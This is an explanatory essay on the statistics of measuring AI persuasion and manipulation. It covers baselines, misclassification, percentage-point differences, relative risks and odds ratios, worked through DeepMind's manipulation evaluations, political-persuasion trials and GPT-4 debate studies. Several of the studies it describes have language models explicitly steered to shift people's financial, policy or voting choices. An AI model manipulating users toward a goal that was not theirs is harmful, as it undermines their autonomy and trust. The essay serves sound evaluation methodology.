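If they took the same quiz again and tossed new coins, 14.9% of their answers would go from right to wrong, and another 14.9% from wrong to right. Accuracy would stay at 70.2%. But a researcher who put a chatbot between the two attempts, and counted only the answers that went from right to wrong, would conclude that it had misled people on 14.9% of the questions. Real participants remember some of their guesses and repeat them, so the share of answers that go from right to wrong without a chatbot would probably be lower.

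Guessing can also make an AI's influence look smaller than it is. If an AI teaches ten people the answer to a two-option question they would otherwise have guessed at, only about five more will get it right, because the other five would have guessed correctly anyway.

Answers on an opinion scale are noisy too. Few people have an exact number in mind when a researcher asks how much they support a policy from 0 to 100, and someone who answers 44 now might answer 53 an hour later. This noise matters most when researchers select people by their first answer, such as when they count flips among those who began opposed.

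Imagine 400 people with steady opinions, a quarter of them at each of four points on the scale. Whenever they answer, their answer comes out ten points too high or ten points too low, with equal probability. Nobody tries to persuade them of anything, and they answer twice:

| Steady opinion | People | First answer below 50 | Of those, second answer above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
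| 45 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 55 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **400** | **200** | **50** |

Of the 200 people who seemed opposed at first, 50 (25%) have flipped, and the group's average answer has risen from 37.5 to 42.5. This is regression to the mean again, because the 200 include 50 people who lean in favour but happened to give a low first answer. The reverse happens among the 200 who first answered above 50, so the average for all 400 does not change.

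How often this happens varies. Very few people in the conspiracy trial crossed 50 after an unrelated chat, but participants were rating a theory they already found convincing. People choosing between two investment funds they have just heard of may well waver more.

In a randomised study, drift of this kind should raise p0 and p1 equally, so the difference between them will not include it.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

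Subtraction doesn't undo all the damage that noise causes. Some people who have come to favour the target choice will be recorded as not favouring it, and the reverse. Statisticians call this misclassification and describe it with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people who truly make the target choice whom the measure records correctly. Specificity is the share of the others whom it records correctly. The rate that researchers observe is then:

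observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in the AI group and the comparison group, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

In the earlier example, 40% of people err alone and 60% err after talking to the AI. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the researchers would record errors in the comparison group for 90% of the 40% who erred and, mistakenly, for 10% of the 60% who did not, a total of 36% + 6% = 42%. In the AI group they would record 54% + 4% = 58%. The observed difference is 16 points instead of 20, or 80% of the true effect, which matches the formula (0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8).

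Errors of this kind can inflate a raw rate, even though they shrink a difference. If a measure has 90% specificity, an AI that never succeeded would still appear to succeed 10% of the time. An imperfect measure therefore makes raw rates close to zero especially hard to interpret.

Automated judges make these errors too. On clear-cut examples, the judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to detect manipulative cues had a sensitivity of 93.8%. Its other scores imply a specificity of about 95%. Together, these rates would preserve roughly nine-tenths of a true difference. On a set of borderline cases, the judge agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, slightly more often than a coin toss would. For APE, Kowal and colleagues found that the evaluator agreed with human raters 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the most harmful topics.

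The formula fails if errors are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose the AI changes nobody's mind, so that 40% of each group truly favour the promoted option, but some people in the AI group choose it out of politeness after a friendly chat. If this lowers specificity from 90% to 80% in that group, the researchers will record 48% choosing the option in the AI group and 42% in the comparison group. They would report an effect of six percentage points when there was none, and a larger sample would make them more confident in the false result.

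### Where researchers draw the line

Baselines also depend on how researchers turn an answer on a scale into a success or a failure. In the DeepMind study, an opposed person had to cross 50 to count as a flip, whereas everyone else had to cover half the remaining distance to the end of the scale to count as having strengthened their view. A person starting at 60 therefore had to reach 80, but a person starting at 90 had to reach only 95. Ordinary wavering could easily produce a move of five points but is much less likely to produce one of twenty.

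The two rules produced very different baselines. Among people who read the cards, flips were about twice as common as strengthened views in finance, but in public policy 31.5% flipped and 46.8% strengthened their views.

A raw rate of about 50% could therefore be impressive in one task and ordinary in another. The explicitly steered model strengthened the views of 49.1% of eligible people in finance and 56.2% in policy, but it beat the cards by 32 percentage points in finance and only 9 in policy.

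Moving the line changes the baseline even if nobody's opinion changes. In the imaginary group of 400, requiring people to pass 60 rather than 50 would cut the share of false flips from 25% to 12.5%. But the stricter rule would also miss people whom the AI had moved from 40 to 58. Researchers should fix the line before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one makes the AI look most or least persuasive.

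Yes-or-no coding can also hide a backfire. Someone who starts at 60 in favour of the promoted fund and ends at 20 has turned firmly against it. Under the DeepMind rules, this person counts as not having strengthened their view, the same as someone who stayed at 60.

### Which petition did people sign?

In the policy experiments, the petition Akbulut and colleagues offered always matched the participant's final opinion. Someone who had talked to a model promoting facial recognition but still opposed it saw a petition against it.

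Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the model's goal. Both descriptions can be right only if the researchers treated people who signed the opposing petition as not having signed. If they counted every signature, a person who resisted the model and signed the opposing petition would count as a success for the model.

The choice could change the result completely. Suppose 30 people in 100 would support facial recognition without the AI and 50 would support it afterwards, and that 40% of people on each side sign whatever petition they see:

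| What the researchers count | Without the AI | With the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every signature | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Signatures in favour of facial recognition | 12 | 20 | 8 |

If researchers count the signatures for both sides together, they find no effect, even though the model won over a net 20 people. They could also find an effect when the model won over nobody, if a lively conversation made people on both sides more willing to sign.

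The same doubt applies to the study's finding that people signed more often after talking to the AI than after reading cards. If the signing rates include every signature, they show that people who talked to the AI were more willing to act on their opinion, whichever side they ended up on. If the rates include only signatures for the model's side, some of the increase may be because more people ended up agreeing with the model.

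Donations went to a campaign group that matched the participant's final opinion, and in the finance task people staked their bonus on their own final allocation, so counts of people who donated or staked money could also include those who acted against the model's goal. Researchers could resolve this by reporting the share of each group who acted in line with the model's goal, who acted against it, and who did nothing.

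## Percentage-point differences in choices and attitudes

The most direct way to take the baseline out of a raw success rate is to subtract it. For the flip rates with the explicitly steered model and the cards in the finance task that Akbulut and colleagues ran, the percentage-point difference is:

p1 − p0 = 65.14% − 35.17% = 30.0 percentage points

If 100 people like these talked to the model instead of reading the cards, about 30 more of them would end up with most of their money in the promoted fund, or about one more person for every 3.3 conversations.

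The 30 is a net figure, because any people the model pushed away from the fund cancel out some of those it moved.

### The margin of error

With a different random split of the same people, both rates would have come out slightly differently. The standard error describes how much the difference between them would typically vary:

standard error = √[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0]

Here n1 and n0 are the numbers of people in the two groups, 502 with the AI and 435 with the cards in the finance task:

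√[(0.651 × 0.349)/502 + (0.352 × 0.648)/435] = √(0.000452 + 0.000524) = 0.031

The standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 23.8 to 36.1 points. Its margin of about six points is wider than the margin for either rate alone but narrower than the two margins added together, because chance errors in separate groups are unlikely to both be large and push the difference in the same direction. Halving the margin would take four times as many participants.

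The interval accounts only for chance, not for participants who chose the fund out of politeness or for differences between these recruits and other people.

### Subgroups and the room above the baseline

A percentage-point difference for a whole group is the average of the differences in its subgroups, weighted by their size. Suppose 60% of the participants in a study are new investors and the rest are experienced:

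| | Share of participants | p0 | p1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New investors | 60% | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Experienced investors | 40% | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 34% | 64% | 30 points |

The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30. An evaluator can therefore report one figure for everyone and then break it down into parts that are consistent with it. Some other measures of uplift do not have this property.

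The difference, p1 − p0, also cannot exceed 100% − p0, because no more than 100% of people can make the target choice. In the finance task, the largest possible difference was 64.8 points. If 85% of people would buy a product anyway, a chatbot that persuaded everyone else would add only 15 points. A chatbot that raised the share of buyers from 10% to 25% would also add 15 points, though 75% of people would still not buy.

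### Relative risk

Dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them gives the relative risk, p1/p0, where "risk" means the probability of any outcome, good or bad. In the finance task it is 65.14/35.17 = 1.85, so people were 85% more likely to flip after talking to the model than after reading cards. A reader who sees only "85% more likely" might think the model changed 85 minds in every 100, when the net figure was 30.

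The two measures can give very different impressions of the same experiments. These are some of the results for explicit steering:

| Outcome | Cards | AI | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: strengthened their view | 16.8% | 49.1% | 32.2 points | 2.91 |
| Finance: flipped | 35.2% | 65.1% | 30.0 points | 1.85 |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 points | 1.20 |
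| Policy: signed a petition | 33.6% | 40.3% | 6.7 points | 1.20 |
| Policy: donated | 12.1% | 14.7% | 2.6 points | 1.22 |

The last three relative risks are almost identical, but the AI added about four times as many stakes per hundred people as it did donations. The first two rows have similar percentage-point differences, but the relative risk is much higher for strengthened views because so few card readers strengthened theirs.

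When the baseline is very small, the relative risk becomes very large and unstable. In the conspiracy trial by Costello and colleagues, only 3 of 197 people crossed the midpoint of the belief scale after an unrelated chat, compared with 75 of 324 after the AI's counterarguments. The difference is 21.6 percentage points, smaller than in the finance task, but the relative risk is 15.2. If one more person in the unrelated-chat group had crossed the midpoint, the relative risk would have been 11.4, and with one fewer it would have been 22.8. Either change would have altered the percentage-point difference by only half a point.

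The relative risk also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. In the finance task, flips were 85% more common with the AI than with the cards. Holding out was 46% less common, at 34.9% with the AI and 64.8% with the cards. The difference is 30 percentage points for either outcome.

The relative risk is still worth knowing. If a chatbot raises the share of people who send money to a fraudster from 0.1% to 0.3%, it triples the number of victims, but "0.2 percentage points" could make the effect sound trivial. Reporting both rates lets readers calculate either measure.

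### Two different kinds of point

Many persuasion studies do not count choices at all. They ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, average the ratings in each group, and report the difference between the averages. Researchers often call this a difference in "percentage points" too, although nobody has counted a percentage of people. A mean shift of 10 points on such a scale is compatible with almost any number of changed choices. Here are three ways to produce one among 100 people, if those above 50 support a policy and those below oppose it:

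| What the AI does | Mean shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Moves all 100 from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 100 |
| Moves 20 from 30 to 80 and leaves 80 at 30 | 10 points | 20 |
| Moves all 100 from 20 to 30 | 10 points | 0 |

The mean shift exactly equals the average of the percentage-point differences at every possible cut-off between 0 and 100, which helps to explain why people confuse the two quantities. The difference at each cut-off is how many more people per hundred are above it with the AI than without. In the first row of the table, the AI moves all 100 people above any cut-off between 45 and 55 and makes no difference at any other, so the average is 10. The mean shift therefore combines the differences at all cut-offs, although a vote or a purchase usually depends on just one.

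The share of people who change sides depends on how many start near the midpoint of the scale. If opinions were spread evenly along a 100-point scale and everyone moved up 10 points, about 10% of people would cross the midpoint, so the change in scale points would equal the change in percentage points. If most people held firm views near the ends, far fewer would cross. In the conspiracy trial, the AI lowered average belief by 13.1 scale points relative to the unrelated chat, but increased the share of people crossing the midpoint by 21.6 percentage points.

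Which quantity is better depends on the question. A mean uses all the information in the ratings and can detect people softening their views before any of them switch. But a shift in the mean alone doesn't show how many votes or sales an AI would change.

### Large studies of political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured the attitudes of 76,977 adults in the UK on a rating scale. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The reported effects are differences in average final opinion between participants who had these conversations and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

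The most persuasive standard model named in the results, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved average opinion by 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 points for an August 2024 version. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points, while telling it to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

These are all mean shifts, so they do not measure how many people switched sides on an issue. The shifts also faded, with 36% to 42% of the original effect remaining when the researchers contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o.

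Some of the study's comparisons are percentages of an effect, which makes them easy to misread. The 41% advantage of a GPT-4o conversation over a written message, for example, is an extra three points on the scale, not an extra 41 people persuaded in every hundred. (The published paper puts the message's effect at 6.1 points, which would make the advantage 48%.)

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) measured both attitudes and choices. The study randomly assigned voters to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. American participants rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). About six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards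 Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The comparison group for each AI was the people whose AI supported the rival candidate:

| Election | Candidate the AI supported | Increase in share choosing that candidate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
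| United States | Harris | 3.06 points | 1.75 to 4.37 |
| United States | Trump | 2.22 points | 1.01 to 3.42 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.43 points | 5.06 to 11.79 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.81 points | 6.74 to 12.87 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.48 points | 4.54 to 14.41 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.25 points | 2.21 to 10.30 |

These are percentage-point differences in choices, so the first row means that about three more people in every hundred said they would vote for Harris. The 3.06 figure measures intended votes among all the American participants, unlike the similar 3.9-point shift in preference, which is a change in average ratings among likely Trump voters.

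Each difference combines two effects, because the comparison group heard the opposite case. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the share intending to vote for her rose by 2.13 points between the start and the end. The other 0.9 points or so must come from people who talked to the pro-Trump AI becoming less likely to choose her. A campaign deciding whether to launch a chatbot would want a comparison with no chatbot, which would probably show an effect nearer two points than three. The before-and-after figure only approximates this comparison, since it includes any change that would have happened anyway.

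The American intervals are also much narrower than the simple formula would give. With two groups of 1,000 people and evenly split votes, the formula gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is larger than an effect of three points. Lin and colleagues achieved a margin of 1.3 points by adjusting for how each person intended to vote before the conversation. Most people's answers do not change, so their first answers predict their last ones well, and removing that predictable variation makes a small effect easier to detect.

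The same study shows a ceiling effect. Participants rated how likely they were to vote at all, and many started at 100%. Among Trump supporters who started below that, the rating ended 4.02 points higher after a conversation with the pro-Trump AI than after one with the pro-Harris AI. Among those who started at 100%, the difference was only 0.80 points. For Harris supporters, with the AIs reversed, the differences were 5.16 and 0.53 points. Nobody at 100% could go higher, so the small differences in those groups can only have come from people becoming less certain to vote after talking to the other side's AI.

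All the vote figures are based on stated intentions rather than votes cast. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real political settings.

### What "nearly three times as effective" means

Kobi Hackenburg, who led the study of 19 models, also led *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), later revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its first three experiments measured attitudes to British policies on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to a group that talked to an AI about something non-political. In the first experiment, members of the public moved average opinion by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 12.9.

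The AI lost this lead when the researchers restricted it to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. It then did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to the amount of information it could fit into a conversation.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Each participant first talked by text to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or to an AI about a non-political topic. According to the abstract, the AI was "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers at raising donations.

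Someone reading that might suppose that nearly three times as many people donated after talking to the AI, or that the AI raised nearly three times as much money. Neither is what the researchers measured. Compared with the control group, people gave 17.2p more on average after talking to the AI and 6.4p more after talking to a canvasser. Dividing 17.2 by 6.4 gives 2.7, so "nearly three times" is a ratio of uplifts in the average amount given. (The paper states these amounts as percentage points of the bonus, a third use of the term.)

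The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Those who gave also gave more, by 12.9p on average. To see how far the possible ratios can diverge, suppose that half the control group donated, giving 41.2p each. The other levels in this table are invented too, but the gaps between the AI and the canvassers, and the uplifts in the average amount, match the published results to within rounding:

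| | Control | Canvassers | AI | AI divided by canvassers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who donate | 50% | 54% | 60% | 1.1 |
| Average gift per person, including those who give nothing | 20.6p | 27.0p | 37.8p | 1.4 |
| Uplift in share who donate | | 4 points | 10 points | 2.5 |
| Uplift in average gift | | 6.4p | 17.2p | 2.7 |

On these figures, the AI attracted 11% more donors and raised 40% more money than the canvassers, and was 2.7 times as effective by the researchers' measure. The 40% is the difference in the charity's total income, which includes money people would have given anyway as well as the extra.

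The levels are invented, but the published gaps limit what the real ones could be. Taken at face value, the gaps imply that between 37% and 78% of the people who talked to a canvasser donated. Adding 6 points to a share in that range increases it by 8% to 16%, so the ratio of donor numbers must have been close to 1.1, well below 3.

Like a relative risk, a ratio of uplifts can vary widely when its denominator is small. The 95% interval for the canvassers' uplift runs from 0.0p to 12.8p. The researchers estimated that the AI raised 10.8p more than the canvassers. If that is right, the AI was only 1.8 times as effective as the canvassers if their uplift was 12.8p, but nearly 12 times as effective if their uplift was 1p. The 10.8p gap is much better established, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p.

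The ratio also depends on how much the control group gives. If the control group had read a leaflet about Save the Children and given 5p more as a result, the AI's uplift would fall to 12.2p and the canvassers' to 1.4p. The AI would then seem almost nine times as effective as the canvassers, although both would have raised the same amounts as before and the gap between them would still be 10.8p.

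## Odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues reported their effects as odds ratios rather than percentage-point differences. In the finance task, the odds ratio for flips was 3.44 for the explicitly steered model compared with the cards.

Odds are another way of writing a probability. They compare the people who make the target choice with the people who don't, instead of with everyone:

odds = p/(1 − p)

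If 75 people in 100 choose a fund, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3. A rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and a rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The rate equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The odds ratio is the odds with the AI divided by the odds without it.

### Working out 3.44

In the finance task, the calculation needs only four counts:

- after talking to the model, 327 people flipped and 175 did not, so the odds were 327/175 = 1.869;
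- after reading the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 153/282 = 0.543.

Dividing 1.869 by 0.543 gives 3.44.

An odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups made the target choice equally often, and a ratio below 1 means that the AI group made it less often. In the health task, the non-explicitly steered model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, giving an odds ratio of 0.73. Dividing the cards' odds by the model's instead would give about 1.4 for the same result. Decreases fall between 0 and 1, while increases can take any value above 1.

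Because the scale is lopsided, researchers usually work out the margin of error on the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, where increases and decreases of the same strength are equally far from zero. The standard error comes from the four counts:

√(1/327 + 1/175 + 1/153 + 1/282) = 0.137

The natural logarithm of 3.44 is 1.237, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives limits of 0.968 and 1.506. Exponentiating these limits gives the 95% interval that Akbulut and colleagues report, 2.63 to 4.51, which extends further above 3.44 than below it.

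### Why it does not mean "3.4 times as likely"

People who talked to the model were 1.85 times as likely to flip as those who read the cards, which is the relative risk. The odds ratio of 3.44 can't be read the same way, because 35.2% of card readers flipped, and 3.44 times 35.2% is 121%. Akbulut and colleagues loosely describe odds ratios as illustrating "the likelihood of specific outcomes".

The odds ratio is larger because it counts the change twice, once in the share of people who switched and once in the share who didn't. After people talked to the model, the first share was 1.85 times as large and the second was smaller by a factor of 1.86. Multiplying the two factors gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

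When a choice is rare, almost everyone holds out in both groups, so the second factor is close to 1 and the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, illustrate this with data on a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplied the risk of a stroke by 0.6 in both a low-risk and a higher-risk group. The odds ratio was also 0.60 in the low-risk group, where about 15 people in 1,000 would have had a stroke without treatment, but it was 0.55 in the higher-risk group, where about 200 in 1,000 would have had one.

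The same thing happens in the DeepMind results for explicit steering:

| Outcome | Difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: strengthened their view | 32.2 points | 2.91 | 4.76 |
| Finance: flipped | 30.0 points | 1.85 | 3.44 |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 10.3 points | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Policy: signed a petition | 6.7 points | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 2.6 points | 1.22 | 1.25 |

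Few people donated, so the odds ratio and the relative risk for donations are nearly equal. About half of the card readers staked their bonus, so a 20% increase in the share of people who staked it corresponds to a 52% increase in the odds.

### An odds ratio without a baseline

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) summarises the model's manipulation tests in one sentence. It reports that the model changed beliefs more than a non-AI baseline did, "with the maximum odds ratio of 3.6x", the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and that the model did not reach the alert threshold. The card gives neither the baseline rate nor the level of the threshold. (It is also the highest of several results, which tends to make it an overestimate.)

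Without the baseline, nobody can turn 3.6 into a number of people. With it, the conversion takes three steps. Suppose 5% of people would make the target choice anyway:

1. Convert the baseline rate to odds: 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.0526 × 3.6 = 0.189.
3. Convert back to a rate: 0.189/1.189 = 15.9%.

The AI would then have added about 11 percentage points. Other baselines give very different answers:

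| Baseline rate | Rate with the AI | Rise | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.9% | 10.9 points | 3.2 |
| 35% | 66.0% | 31.0 points | 1.9 |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 97.0% | 7.0 points | 1.1 |

The "x" in "3.6x" encourages people to read it as "3.6 times as many", which would be roughly right only in the first row.

An odds ratio does put a ceiling on the effect, even when the baseline is missing. For an odds ratio above 1, the largest possible percentage-point difference is:

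(√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1)

An odds ratio of 3.6 can produce a difference of at most 31 percentage points, at a baseline of about 35%. The finance result has an odds ratio of 3.44, and its baseline is almost exactly the one that gives the largest difference for that ratio. The same odds ratio would therefore mean a smaller difference at nearly any other baseline.

The DeepMind experiments also suggest what the missing baseline might be. Across the three domains, between 16.8% and 57.7% of card readers met the researchers' two criteria for a changed belief. If the model card's baseline was in that range, its odds ratio of 3.6 would mean a rise of between 25 and 31 percentage points. That range is fairly narrow, but it applies only to tasks like these. If 0.1% of people would send money to a fraudster anyway, the same odds ratio would add about a quarter of a percentage point.

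Akbulut and colleagues do not report the figure of 3.6 among their odds ratios for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest of which is 4.76. The 3.6 figure may come from an earlier, smaller round of testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in Britain, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards. The researchers compared the two groups using what they call a "comparative odds ratio".

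An odds ratio from a study of that size would be imprecise. If half of each group had started out opposed, and 35% of the opposed card readers had flipped, the 95% interval around 3.6 would run from about 2.2 to 6.0. From that 35% baseline, those limits correspond to rises of about 19 and 41 percentage points.

### Why odds ratios do not average out

Unlike percentage-point differences, the odds ratios of subgroups don't average out to the odds ratio for the whole group. Suppose half the participants in a study are older and half are younger, and that in each half the researchers randomly assign people to the AI or the comparison group:

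| | Without the AI | With the AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| Younger people | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| Everyone | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.45 |

The odds ratio is 4 for both older and younger people, but 3.45 for everyone together. The two age groups are the same size, and the same share of each talks to the AI, so there is no confounding (a hidden difference between people who talk to the AI and people who don't that distorts the comparison).

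The odds ratio shrinks when the two groups are pooled because pooling lowers the odds with the AI by more than the odds without it. Without the AI, the odds are 0.25 for older people and 1 for younger people, which average 0.625. The odds for everyone, calculated from the average rate of 35%, are 0.538, or 14% lower. With the AI, the odds are 1 for older people and 4 for younger people, which average 2.5. The average rate of 65% gives odds of 1.857, or 26% lower.

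Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. Colnet and colleagues define a measure as collapsible if its value for a population is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The percentage-point difference is collapsible, with each subgroup weighted by its size. The relative risk is too, if the weights also account for each subgroup's baseline. The odds ratio is not collapsible, and its overall value can even fall outside the range of the subgroup values, as it does here.

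Their own example, an invented drug trial, is more extreme. The odds ratio is about 0.17 within each sex but 0.26 for men and women combined. A reader who saw only the combined figure would think the drug weaker than it is in either sex.

The gap between the subgroup and overall odds ratios grows as the subgroups' baselines move apart. Suppose the AI again has an odds ratio of 4 in two equal groups, but their baselines are 5% and 80%. Their rates rise to 17.4% and 94.1%, so the overall rate rises from 42.5% to 55.8%, which is an odds ratio of 1.7.

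This affects how to read the DeepMind figures, because Akbulut and colleagues pooled the results from Britain, the United States and India before calculating their odds ratios. If the three countries had the same odds ratio for finance but different baseline rates, that shared odds ratio would be higher than the pooled figure of 3.44.

### Adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios

Researchers often adjust for participants' characteristics, such as age, party or initial opinion. In a randomised experiment, adjusting a percentage-point difference mainly makes the estimate more precise, but adjusting an odds ratio also changes the quantity being estimated.

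In the example with older and younger people, a researcher who ignored age would report an odds ratio of 3.45, and one who adjusted for it would report 4. Both are correct. The first is a marginal odds ratio, which compares everyone with the AI to everyone without it. The second is a conditional odds ratio, which compares people of the same age with and without the AI. A conditional odds ratio depends on which characteristics the researchers adjusted for, so a report needs to list them.

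*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a conditional odds ratio in a persuasion experiment with 1,523 participants, who each covered about four topics. The outcome was whether a participant's opinion moved towards the side the language model argued for. The statistical model included several background characteristics and a "random intercept" for each participant, which gave each person their own baseline odds. The odds ratio therefore describes the change in odds for a given person, with their baseline held fixed. If people differ greatly in how readily they change their minds, it could be much further from 1 than the odds ratio for the whole group.

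Combining an adjusted odds ratio with an overall baseline can therefore give a badly wrong answer. In the example with baselines of 5% and 80%, the adjusted odds ratio is 4 and the overall baseline is 42.5%. The three-step conversion then gives a rise of 32 percentage points, but the true rise is 13.

### Getting percentage points from a logistic regression

Most adjusted odds ratios come from logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of the odds by adding up contributions from each characteristic. For the older and younger people, with baselines of 20% and 50%, the fitted model would be:

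log odds = −1.386 + 1.386 × AI + 1.386 × younger

"AI" is 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for the rest, and "younger" is 1 for younger people and 0 for older ones. The three numbers match only because the example uses round figures. The adjusted odds ratio is the constant e raised to the power of the AI coefficient, or e^1.386 = 4.

Researchers who have the data can turn this model into a percentage-point difference by averaging its predictions:

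1. Take everyone in the study, whichever group they were in, and set "AI" to 1. Leave their other characteristics alone.
2. Use the model to predict each person's probability of making the target choice. Here it is 50% for each older person and 80% for each younger one.
3. Average these predictions over everyone, which gives 65%.
4. Set "AI" to 0 for the same people and predict again. The probabilities are now 20% and 50%, and their average is 35%.
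5. Subtract the second average from the first: 65% − 35% = 30 percentage points.

This method is called standardisation. The two averages, 65% and 35%, also give the unadjusted odds ratio of 3.45. To get a margin of error, researchers can repeat all five steps on many random resamples of the participants and see how much the answer varies. If the model includes random intercepts, they must also average over the range of baselines that those intercepts represent.

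A common shortcut is to make one prediction for an "average" participant instead of averaging the predictions for everyone. In this example, the average participant has a value of 0.5 for "younger", which no real participant has. The model predicts 66.7% for this participant with the AI and 33.3% without it, a difference of 33 points instead of 30.

Researchers can also average the predictions over a different mix of people. If 80% of the people who will use a chatbot are older, the predicted rates are 56% with the AI and 26% without it. The difference is still 30 points because it is 30 points in both age groups. But the unadjusted odds ratio rises from 3.45 to 3.62, even though the AI's effect within each age group is the same.

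### The case for odds ratios

Researchers use odds ratios despite these problems partly because they are easy to get from logistic regression, in which a single coefficient gives the odds ratio for the AI.

Odds ratios also never predict impossible rates. If we apply the finance result to people with a baseline of 85%, adding 30 percentage points gives 115%, and multiplying by the relative risk of 1.85 gives 157%. Multiplying the odds by 3.44 gives a rate of 95%. That prediction could still be wrong, because the odds ratio may not be the same at another baseline.

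Another advantage is symmetry. The relative risk gives a different impression depending on whether researchers count a choice or its opposite, whereas the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. In the finance task, it is 4.76 for strengthened views and 1/4.76, or 0.21, for views that were not strengthened. Colnet and colleagues note that people usually count this in favour of the odds ratio over the relative risk. The percentage-point difference is also symmetric, at 32 points either way with only the sign changing.

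Odds ratios are also useful when researchers can't observe rates. To study rare harms, researchers may have to start with the victims, for example by asking people who lost money to a scam and people who didn't whether a chatbot had advised them. Such a study can't show how common scams are, because the researchers chose how many victims to interview. It can still estimate the odds ratio, because comparing the odds of chatbot use between victims and non-victims gives the same ratio as comparing the odds of being scammed between chatbot users and non-users. In the finance task, the odds of having talked to the model were 327/153 among people who flipped and 175/282 among those who didn't. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.44 again. A real study of this kind would lack random assignment, so people who consult chatbots might differ in other ways from those who don't.

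### GPT-4 in debates

Odds ratios can also summarise answers on an ordered scale. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers recoded the ratings so that higher numbers meant more agreement with the opponent.

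In the main result, debating GPT-4 when it had participants' personal details raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%), compared with debating a person who had no such details. This is an odds ratio of 1.81.

A five-point scale can be split into "higher" and "lower" answers in four places: above 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each split has its own odds, and the 1.81 is a single ratio that applies to all four. Salvi and colleagues chose a model for ordered answers because the steps on the scale may not be equally large. Moving someone from "neutral" to 4, for example, might take more persuading than moving them from 4 to 5. The model also accounts for each person's rating before the debate, so the 1.81 is an adjusted odds ratio.

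Suppose 30% of those who debated a person gave a final rating of 4 or 5. Multiplying their odds by 1.81 would raise that share to about 44%. That is an increase of 14 percentage points, or 46% more people, so the result does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. By the ceiling formula, an odds ratio of 1.81 can't add more than about 15 points at any of the four splits.

A higher final rating also doesn't mean that someone changed their mind in the opponent's favour. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue for, and so away from their opponent. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from avoiding the shift away from the opponent that occurred in debates between people. No group skipped the debate, so the study can't show how ratings would have changed without one.

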